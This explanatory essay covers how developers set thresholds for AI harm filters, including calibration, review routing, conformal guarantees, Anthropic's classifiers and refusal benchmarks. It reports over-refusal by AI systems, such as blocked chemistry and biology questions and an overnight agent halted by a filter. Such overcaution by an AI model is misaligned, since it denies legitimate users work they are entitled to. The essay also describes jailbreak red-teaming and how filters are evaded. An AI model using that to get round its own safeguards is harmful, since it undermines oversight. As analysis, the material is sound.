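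A common cause of bad calibration is training data with a larger share of harmful examples than real outputs have. Elkan gives a formula for correcting this. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the detector gives an output a 99% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only 0.01% of real outputs are harmful, the odds before any check are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that harmful and good outputs each look the same as they did in training.

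To check calibration, developers can have people label a random sample of outputs, group the outputs by predicted probability, and compare each group's prediction with the share that is actually harmful. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) measured this error for six language models on tasks such as answering factual questions and finding names in a text. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The expected calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.61, and the models were most overconfident on tasks where they were most often wrong. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

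Many scorers don't produce probabilities. A reward model's score, for example, shows only how an answer compares with others. Even a score between 0 and 1 can be hard to interpret. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study.

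Developers can turn such scores into probabilities with the same kind of labelled sample. If people find 15 harmful outputs among 1,000 with harm scores between 2 and 3, developers can assign a 1.5% chance of harm to a new output in that range. Or developers can try many thresholds on the labelled outputs, add up the cost of the mistakes at each, and keep the one with the lowest total. Elkan recommends this kind of search for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities. In a lending example from SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, the formula gives 0.75, but the lowest-cost threshold for one model was substantially different. According to the slides, developers should choose the threshold on data that did not train the model, since otherwise it may fit chance patterns in the training set.

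Both methods work only if a score means the same thing for every prompt, which training on comparisons doesn't ensure. When a miss would be extremely harmful, the formula also gives a precise, very low threshold that developers may have no practical way to check, because confirming a rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of labelled outputs.

### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

A system can also send an output to a person before deciding. Chow (1957) analysed this option for machines that read characters, with separate costs for errors, rejections and correct readings. Under Chow's rule, the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

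Suppose blocking a good output costs 1, showing a bad one costs 100, and a review that is always correct costs 0.2. If an output has probability p of being bad, the expected cost is 100p for showing it, 1 − p for blocking it, and 0.2 for reviewing it.

| Probability of harm | Show | Block | Review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Show |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Review |
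| 0.3 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Review |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Block |

Review has a lower expected cost than showing the output when 100p is more than 0.2, which means p is above 0.002. It has a lower expected cost than blocking when 1 − p is more than 0.2, which means p is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. Here, a detector can confuse 0.88 with 0.96 without changing the decision, but confusing 0.001 with 0.003 changes it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of cases.

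Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range in which a review is worthwhile. If a reviewer approves 10% of harmful outputs and blocks 5% of good ones, the expected cost of a review is 0.2 + 10p + 0.05(1 − p).

| Reviewers | A review pays when p is between |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.002 and 0.8 |
| Approve 10% of harmful outputs, block 5% of good ones | 0.0028 and 0.068 |
| Approve 30% of harmful outputs, block 5% of good ones | 0.0036 and 0.024 |

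The upper limit falls much further than the lower one rises. When an output has a 30% chance of being harmful, a reviewer who approves one in ten harmful outputs adds an expected cost of 3, while blocking the output costs only 0.7. The most suspicious outputs should therefore be blocked without going to a fallible reviewer. Requiring two reviewers to approve an output would raise the upper limit from 0.068 to about 0.26, but only if their mistakes were independent, and it would double the work per case.

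The last row could describe reviewers rushing through a long queue. If 5,000 outputs a day qualify for review and the staff can read only 1,000 carefully, the system has to choose among them. A perfect review saves the most when showing and blocking cost nearly the same, which happens here at p of about 0.01. Developers can select these cases by raising the price of a review in the formula until the queue is short enough. At a price of 0.5, perfect reviewers would receive only outputs with p between 0.005 and 0.5.

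The reviewer can also be a stronger model. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had cheap models judge which of two answers people would prefer, and passed a case to a more expensive model only when the cheap one was not confident. On part of a large collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The combined system guaranteed more than 80% agreement on the cases it decided, almost 80% of the total.

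Extra review doesn't always help. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a filter on users' prompts with a version that also reviews some of the answers. When both versions refused the same share of harmless prompts, the extra review helped only slightly on the main test data and didn't help consistently on data held back for a final test. A developer who adds a review step without adjusting the first filter might credit the new step with an improvement they could have achieved just by changing the filter's threshold.

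### Deciding which candidates deserve a costly check

When a system can generate more candidates, it also has to decide whether to check the current one or try another. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that can score every candidate using few resources but need many more to determine whether a candidate is correct, for example by running a long series of software tests.

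If the system expects to spend J in total to find a correct answer from scratch, then a check that has a probability h of succeeding has an expected value of h × J. It is worth paying for when this is more than the price of the check:

check when h > price of the check / J

Suppose generating and scoring a candidate costs 1 and a check costs 20. One candidate in ten gets a high score. Half of the high scorers are correct, compared with 1% of the rest. If the system checks only the high scorers, each candidate costs 3 on average and 5% of candidates lead to success, so the average cost per success, J, is 3/0.05, or 60. The break-even probability is 20/60, or one in three, so only the high scorers are worth checking. Checking every candidate would raise the average cost per success to 356.

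Developers don't know these probabilities in advance, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Dughmi and colleagues propose a method, ADAP, that works in rounds with a roughly doubling budget. In each round it generates new candidates, adds them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, and checks those with the highest scores until one passes. ADAP uses only the order of the scores, so the scorer needn't be calibrated, but a higher score must never mean a lower chance of passing. They prove that, under this assumption, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of an ideal system that knows all the probabilities.

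A factor of 154 is too large to be reassuring in practice, but ADAP did much better in the experiments. It always found a correct answer on problems for which the model had produced at least one correct candidate. A fixed plan uses the same number of candidates and checks for every problem, and the smallest one that also always succeeded needed 2.9 times ADAP's budget in mathematics and 5.5 times in programming. With ADAP's average budget, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials. ADAP would never stop on a problem that the model can't solve, so a real system also needs a budget limit.

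The assumption about scores fails if the scorer ranks the bleach recipe first. ADAP would then waste money checking one dangerous answer after another, but a reliable check would still keep those answers from the user.

### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Developers who can't agree on how heavily to weigh a miss can set a limit instead, for example that at most 5% of harmful outputs may reach users, and then block as few good outputs as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. The best rule ranks each kind of output by the ratio of its frequency among harmful outputs to its frequency among good ones, then blocks from the top of the list until the miss rate is within the limit. With a fixed base rate, this gives the same order as ranking by p, so the two approaches differ only in how they choose the threshold.

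A limit still implies a price. Suppose a detector offers these options for the million outputs in the earlier example.

| Limit on the miss rate | Harmful outputs shown | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 9,999 |
| 1% | 1 | 60,000 |

Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% blocks about 1,600 additional good outputs for each miss it prevents, and tightening it from 5% to 1% blocks about 12,500. Developers who choose 1% over 5% are implicitly treating a miss as at least 12,500 times as bad as a blocked good output.

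A limit on the miss rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is easier to maintain when nobody knows how common harmful outputs are. But it limits only the share of harmful outputs that get through, so the amount of harm can still grow. If the number of harmful outputs rises from 100 to 1,000, a 5% miss rate lets through 50 instead of five.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A detector that misses 1% of harmful outputs in a test may miss more in use, because chance partly determined which cases were in the test. Conformal methods set a threshold that allows for this. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a general version, which can keep a harm detector's miss rate at or below 1%.

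1. Collect 1,000 harmful outputs of the kind the detector will face, with labels from people. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the detector on them and sort its scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each possible threshold, count the misses, which are the outputs with scores below it.
4. Add one to the number of misses and one to the number of outputs, then divide. This treats the next, unseen output as if it were a miss.
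5. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most 1%, because a higher threshold blocks fewer good outputs.

Nine misses give 10/1,001, just under 1%, and ten give 11/1,001, which is too high. So the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the next harmful output comes from the same source as the other 1,000, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The detector misses it only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001.

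The general formula replaces misses with any loss that has a maximum and never grows as the system becomes more cautious:

(n × average loss on the calibration set + maximum loss) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a program that marks growths in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the program could miss. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

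As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. In the example with 1,000 harmful outputs, the chosen threshold would have a true miss rate above 1% for nearly half of all possible calibration sets. Developers who want 95% confidence that the threshold they deploy meets the 1% limit could allow only four misses instead of nine. For a limit of one in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 harmful outputs, and the detector may not miss any of them.

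The proof doesn't require a good detector. A useless one would meet the limit by blocking nearly everything, because the guarantee covers only the mistake of letting bad outputs through.

### Guarantees for language models

For an acceptance test, it is often more useful to limit the share of accepted outputs that are bad. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, propose a method for this and apply it to machine-written reports on chest X-rays. They train a scorer to predict whether a report is acceptable, then compare each new report's score with the scores of a calibration set of already judged reports. Suppose this set has 499 reports, and only two bad ones score at least as high as the new report. The new report's p-value is (2 + 1)/(499 + 1), or 0.006, which measures how often a bad report would score that high.

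The system then sorts all the new reports by p-value. With 100 new reports and a limit of 5%, it can accept the 12 with the lowest p-values if the twelfth is at most 0.05 × 12/100, which is 0.006. At that cutoff, the expected number of bad reports that qualify is at most 0.6, which is 5% of 12. The system accepts the longest list that passes this test, and people can examine the rest.

In an experiment on trivia questions, the method stayed within its limits, while a simpler rule based on the language model's own confidence did not. With a 5% limit, the method accepted about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough. Both models are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model writes the answers.

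The guarantee depends on the labels. In the X-ray experiment, a report counted as acceptable if a program found that it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the program can disagree with human judgement. If raters wrongly approve a bleach recipe, it counts as a good answer under the guarantee.

Chen and colleagues use averaged human ratings as labels and limit the worst harm instead of the average harm. Their measure of the worst harm can be, for example, the average harm rating in the worst 5% of cases, which a low overall average might hide. People rate every candidate for each prompt in the calibration set. For each possible cutoff on the machine's harm score, the method finds each prompt's worst human rating among the candidates that pass. It then chooses the loosest cutoff that keeps the measure, calculated from these ratings,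 below the limit. If no candidate passes, the system doesn't answer.

The limit applies to the worst candidate that passes, so the system can then rank the passing candidates by any method. This addresses the problem with best-of-n, where selection favours candidates that the scorer overrates. However, people must rate whole pools of candidates, and one bad candidate that passes can force a much stricter cutoff. The main version of the guarantee is also approximate and becomes exact only as the calibration set grows.

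Other recent methods apply guarantees at different stages. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only when it is confident enough, which limits the share of its verdicts that are wrong. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks each claim as the model writes, so the system can replace an unsafe claim before the answer is finished.

No threshold can rescue a model that is wrong too often. Kotte explains that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the limit is α, the system must hold back at least this share:

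(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 24% of a system's outputs are wrong and the limit is 10% wrong among those it releases, it must hold back at least 15.6% of all outputs, even if it holds back only wrong ones. On one set of factual questions, the models averaged 80% wrong, so a system with the same limit would have to hold back at least 78%. Developers can work out this minimum from a small labelled sample before they build anything. Real scorers also hold back some correct answers, so the true figure is higher.

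### When future cases differ from past ones

The guarantees assume that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about them. This assumption fails when users ask new kinds of questions, or when a developer replaces the model or adds best-of-n after calibrating on single outputs.

Reweighting the calibration cases can correct for a known change in the mix of prompts. If 10% of the calibration prompts were in Thai but 40% of real ones are, each Thai case should count four times as much, and the others two thirds as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this weighting restores the guarantee if the relation between prompts and correct labels has stayed the same.

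Thresholds are harder to set when the data changes in unknown ways. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another in 16 combinations, all with overall error rates above the limit. The accepted outputs still exceeded the limit in 14 of them. A method that adjusted its threshold after each result failed just as often, at all seven adjustment speeds tested. It worked well when the change was gradual, and in one test it cut violations from 60% to 4%. A monitor that also received the correct answers for held-back outputs did not certify any of the 16 combinations. To get this warning, developers have to keep paying people to label held-back outputs.

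### Objections to pricing errors

Any threshold implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors, even if nobody names one. A threshold of 0.01, for example, treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a blocked good output. Elkan's framework doesn't require these costs to be in money, so they can also be lost time or the severity of an illness. Only a system that blocks everything gives a miss infinite weight, and a medical chatbot that never answers can also lead to deaths. This is a problem for the view, which many people would share, that no number of blocked recipes can balance a death caused by bad medical advice.

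This reply shows that there is a trade-off, but not that anyone knows the right ratio. If reasonable estimates of the ratio run from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.000001. A limit on the miss rate is then easier to defend, because people can debate it directly and developers can publish the number of good outputs it blocks.

Summing the costs of errors also leaves out who bears them. Suppose a harm detector wrongly blocks 5% of good messages from speakers of a minority dialect and 0.5% of everyone else's. If those speakers write a tenth of the good messages, the overall false positive rate is 0.95%, which looks low. When the detector misses a harmful message, the person harmed may be someone who never used the system, such as the target of a threat.

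Developers can respond by setting limits for each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to meet several limits at once by calculating a threshold for each and using the most cautious. That works when all the limits concern misses. A limit on wrongly blocked messages requires moving the threshold in the opposite direction, and if the detector is too weak, no single threshold satisfies both. Developers then have to improve the detector for the dialect or decide whose burden counts for more, which the formula doesn't determine.

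People also adapt to a filter. Someone whose request is blocked may reword it until it passes, so the harmful requests the detector later sees won't resemble those in its calibration set. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports a related problem even without such adaptation. Harmful prompts from one standard test received much higher harm scores on average than those from another, so a threshold that works on the first test may miss more harmful prompts from the second.

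Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address this by counting the worst result over a defined set of changes to each calibration case. If developers prepare 50 rewordings of every harmful request, the guarantee covers those 50 but not any others an attacker finds. It also requires a lower threshold, which blocks more good outputs. Regular recalibration helps with habits that change slowly, but a determined attacker looks for the cases that the detector misses, and a miss rate of 1% on ordinary harmful requests is little help in predicting how long that search will take.

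## What do false positives cost when a missed harm could be grave?

A harm detector that screens for weapons instructions needs a very low threshold for blocking, because a miss could contribute to many deaths, while a wrongly blocked answer usually wastes some of one person's time. But the same few people are wrongly blocked again and again, because they use the same words as someone planning harm. They include chemists who study how nerve agents affect the body, pharmacists who ask what dose of a drug is lethal and security engineers who analyse malware.

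Suppose a detector wrongly blocks 5% of harmless questions about chemistry and 0.01% of all other harmless questions, and 1% of harmless questions are about chemistry. The overall false positive rate is only 0.06%. But a chemist who asks 20 harmless chemistry questions a day is refused about once a day, while someone who asks 20 harmless questions a day about other things is refused about once in 500 days.

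### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic developed to stop its chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One detector checks the user's request. Another checks the answer while Claude is writing it and can stop it.

The developers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. In a simple model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. With full answers, the chance of completing 50 steps is about 8%. If the filter reduces four in ten answers to half the detail, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance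 of completing all 50 falls to about one in 470,000. Sharma and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration, since real steps depend on one another and people can recover from mistakes. Still, it suggests that a filter can prevent much of the harm without blocking every doubtful answer.

In a two-month test of an early prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But at the same settings it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The next version covered only chemical weapons. The team trained its detectors on many more harmless topics and set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts and accepted whatever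 miss rate resulted.

In automated tests, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that one participant in a week-long public challenge still found a universal jailbreak for this version.

Human ratings played little part in training these detectors. People wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It allows school chemistry, for example, but not advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers on each topic, and software translated and reworded them. Contractors supplied additional harmless requests. LaMDA's developers, by contrast, had several people judge each response and trained the model on their votes.

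Written rules let developers cover a new danger without waiting for thousands of ratings. But the number of false positives will then depend largely on how well the rules describe harmless work. Adding the examples based on permitted topics improved detection by more than 40%, probably because the detectors learned to recognise harmless requests and could use lower thresholds without blocking more of them. The team also found that they could reduce false positives by finding harmless topics that the detectors often blocked, adding them to the list of permitted topics and retraining.

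### Why a cheap first check can flag too much

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's filter. It checks each request and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This increased the compute needed to run the filter by about 50%, so the team added a first check that uses little compute.

The first check is a linear probe. While Claude writes, its internal calculations produce long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. Claude calculates these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring pieces of text, so a single suspicious word is less likely to stop an answer.

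If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second score

The system refuses only if the final score is too high. Over one month, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of 10 million exchanges, the probe would send 550,000 to the second check and the system would refuse 5,000. If the system had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

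A false positive at the first check therefore adds a little computing time instead of blocking an answer, so the developers can set its threshold low and catch more harmful exchanges. The second check works like the human review in Chow's rule, except that a machine does it. The cascade can't recover from a miss at the first check, though. If the probe sends 99% of harmful exchanges to the second check, and the second check catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%.

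The two checks also tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched a separate detector's less closely than two separate detectors' scores matched each other. Weaver, which combines weak scorers, also relies on its scorers making different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system uses roughly 1% extra computing.

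### What the refusal rates measure

In 10 million exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 refusals and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000. Both rates can include correct refusals of harmful requests, so neither is a false positive rate.

The 0.38% increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be close to zero or well above 0.38%. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries.

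Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful and the system caught 950 of them. The other 4,050 refusals would be false positives, a rate of 0.04%. If no exchange was harmful, all 5,000 refusals would be false positives, and the rate would be 0.05%. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the true rate that month could not have been much higher than 0.05%.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. That overstates how much the design improved, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their own implementation of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

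| System | Refusals per 10 million exchanges | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 7,300 | 100% | 19 |
| Request and answer read together | 3,800 | 150% | 9 |
| With a cheap first check | 3,600 | 28% | 9 |
| Final system, with the probe | 5,000 | 3.5% | 5 |

On this comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the earlier design to the final system. The final system refused more than the version just before it but cost an eighth as much to run. It may also be harder to defeat, but the evidence is weak because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities in either version, with one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the version before it.

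Averages over all traffic also hide the burden on specialists. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons detectors on harmless exam questions, where every flag is a false positive. The detectors flagged 1.5% of a general set of chemistry questions and 26% of a graduate-level set. In real users' conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the detectors blocked another 3.4%, about nine times what they added across all traffic. Larger detectors generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry. The newer system may also burden specialists, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate detectors did.

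### Testing for unnecessary refusals

Ordinary traffic contains few difficult cases, so researchers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An early test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The later OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and it found that among 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

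Measuring both false positives and missed harms at a given threshold requires harmless and harmful prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used XSTest and AdvBench, a set of 520 openly harmful requests. Jev, a scoring model, blocked any request whose harm score reached the threshold, and a small language model received the rest.

| Threshold | AdvBench requests answered | XSTest unsafe requests answered | XSTest safe requests refused |
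|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | about 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

The two thresholds give almost the same result on AdvBench, but on XSTest the higher one, 0.765, lets through nearly twice as many unsafe requests. AdvBench requests had an average harm score of 0.98, so nearly all of them were far above either threshold. The unsafe XSTest requests averaged 0.87, and more of them fell between the two thresholds. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would choose 0.765 and conclude that it made almost no difference to safety.

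At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocked a question about choking an opponent in judo and the question "What is suicide?", which a nursing student might well ask. The version that also reviewed some answers, without seeing the questions, blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a television show. Reading the question and answer together might prevent this kind of mistake.

These percentages are approximate. "Answered" means the user received a reply, not that the reply was harmful. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's replies to harmful requests and found that six were harmless. The share of safe requests refused was also hard to predict. A threshold chosen to refuse at most 10% of them in one part of the data refused 14% in the rest.

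More recent tests focus on specialists. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design requests that ask for the same kind of work on different targets. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or a bacterial toxin. The researchers gave each request to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models, so a biologist's chance of getting help depends heavily on which model she uses.

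Weidener and colleagues argue that a total refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, since a model can refuse the wrong requests. They use Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A model that refuses 80% of the riskiest requests and 5% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.75, and one that refuses everything has a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, although it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

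The measure treats refusing the riskiest group as correct, which is debatable. A protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment for poisoning, so some of those refusals may also block useful work. The researchers have a stake in the question, since they work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and mention their own experience of models refusing routine tasks. Three language models did the judging. But the test does capture an easily overlooked problem, which is that a refusal at any step can stop the whole job when a model runs a series of steps for a scientist.

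### What happens after a flag

How much a false positive hurts users also depends on what the system does next. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, while a fallback gives her one from a weaker model. Verified access lets approved users avoid some blocks.

Anthropic uses both refusals and fallbacks. When its detectors flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Developers who reached Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The newer models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also fall back to Opus 4.8 when a request looks like offensive hacking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the detectors check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text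 the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

If a weaker model answers flagged requests instead of the system refusing them, each false positive does less harm, so the threshold formula gives a lower threshold and more requests are flagged. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 1,000, refusing a good request causes a loss of 1, and giving it a weaker answer causes a loss of 0.2. If the weaker model can't help with the harm, the best threshold falls from about 0.001 to 0.0002. If ten times as many good requests then exceed the threshold, users lose twice as much in total as they did with refusals. If the weaker model can help with the harm, the fallback prevents less of it than refusing would.

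Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. Otherwise, someone who gets a poor answer from the weaker model may think it is the best the stronger one can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change of model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had set the safeguards too strictly. The company promised to notify users when its restriction on advanced AI research triggered a fallback, and to reduce false positives in biology.

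If users of Fable 5 and 5.1 turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Some false positives also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology detectors block. It does this to make coordinated attacks more expensive, and it says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

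OpenAI relies more on verified access. Organisations can request to use its main models for biology by describing themselves and their planned work, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* says the company trained a specialised model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, with user vetting as the main safeguard. The company takes a similar approach to computer security. It offers vetted researchers a model with fewer restrictions and limits the least restricted version to authorised defenders of critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.

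Vetting works by lowering the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose one public request in 10,000 is harmful, and a suspicious phrase raises the chance that a request is harmful to 1%. If only one request in a million from vetted users is harmful, the same phrase raises the chance to only about 0.01%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the system would block the public request and answer the vetted one. This depends on reliable vetting, since an attacker with a stolen account would be treated as a vetted user.

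False positives then fall mainly on people who can't get verified. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions under contract with the company, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains of blocks on normal tasks such as debugging code and summarising results. The user adds that verified access seems to be available only in the US, or is hard for individuals to get. In another post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user says the biology filter stopped OpenAI's coding tool after they had left it to work overnight before a deadline.

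Nobody has verified these complaints, and people with no problems rarely post about it, so the complaints don't show how common the blocks are. But a refusal rate would count the lost night as one refusal, the same as a blocked question that someone rewords in ten seconds.

### When the false positive is the dangerous mistake

Doctors who check a medical chatbot's answers before patients see them are running an acceptance test, so a false positive is a dangerous answer they approve.

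How the doctors' votes are combined can matter as much as their skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five doctors check each answer. Each notices a dangerous error 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a good answer 5% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Dangerous answers approved | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five approve | 68% | 0.1% |
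| At least four of five approve | 34% | 2.3% |
| All five approve | 8% | 23% |

A majority vote approves most of the dangerous answers, because usually only one or two doctors notice the problem. Averaging has the same weakness. If four doctors give an answer 5 out of 5 and the fifth, who noticed a wrong dose, gives it 1, the average is still 4.2.

Now suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. Majority voting approves about 14 of them and rejects one good answer. Requiring all five doctors to agree approves one or two dangerous answers and rejects about 220 good ones. The stricter rule rejects about 18 more good answers for each additional dangerous one it stops. If a doctor spends five minutes replacing each rejected answer, preventing one possible poisoning takes about an hour and a half of work, which most people would think worthwhile. If the patient instead waits a week for advice,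 the rejections could also do serious harm.

The stricter rule doesn't help with an error that all five doctors would miss, such as a drug interaction that only a pharmacist would notice.

A bad answer can also pass a checklist. An X-ray report could pass Gui and colleagues' test by matching 12 of 14 findings and still miss a collapsed lung. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they used a language model to judge whether jailbreak attempts had produced detailed answers. The model gave points for expected facts and phrases, so some participants scored well with very long answers. The researchers believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. A long medical answer could likewise include everything on a checklist and still give the wrong dose.

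### An early filter trained on human labels

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how strict a filter could be before people noticed a loss of quality. It used a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next, and the filter had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured.

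Unlike Anthropic's filter, this one learned from human judgements. Contractors labelled each sentence as injurious, not injurious or unsure, and the filter trained on about 166,000 labelled examples. The researchers counted every "unsure" as injurious, so doubt led to rejection, as it does when all five doctors have to agree.

To set the threshold, they had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and choose the better. If people chose the filtered sentences 50% of the time, the filter had not reduced quality. They then used the lowest threshold at which they could be confident this rate was above 48%. For the final version, this meant rejecting any sentence with a harm score above 0.18%.

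The final filter missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. Yet people preferred the filtered sentences 49.4% of the time (with a margin of error of about 0.7 points), so rejecting a quarter of the harmless sentences had almost no effect on quality.

False positives mattered so little because the system could write another sentence. It rejected 50% to 60% of its attempts, so it needed a little over two attempts per sentence on average. A story can continue in many ways, and the reader never sees the rejected sentences. But a biologist who asks about a particular toxin can't use an answer about a different one, so a false positive rate of 24.5% would be a much bigger problem for her.

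The filter missed fewer than one in 1,000 injuries in ordinary story sentences, but deliberate effort could still defeat it. The researchers paid people to write sentences describing injuries that the filter would accept, and trained it on the results. After this training, people using a software tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new sentence that got past the filter, up from 13.

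## What do false positives cost when little is at stake?

Many programmers now have an AI system comment on their code before a colleague reads it. The programmer submits a set of changes, called a "pull request" on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the system attaches comments to particular lines, such as "this loop never ends" or "this name is misspelt". Programmers can act on a comment, argue with it or ignore it, and companies use these reactions to decide which comments to keep showing.

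The filter here is an acceptance test in which a positive means that a comment is worth showing. A false positive is therefore a useless comment that takes a little of a developer's attention. Holding back a useful comment usually does little harm either, because the developer is no worse off than without the tool.

Suppose a useful comment saves 15 minutes and a useless one wastes one minute. Under the threshold rule for acceptance tests, a comment is worth showing if its chance of being useful is above 1 / (1 + 15), or about 6%.

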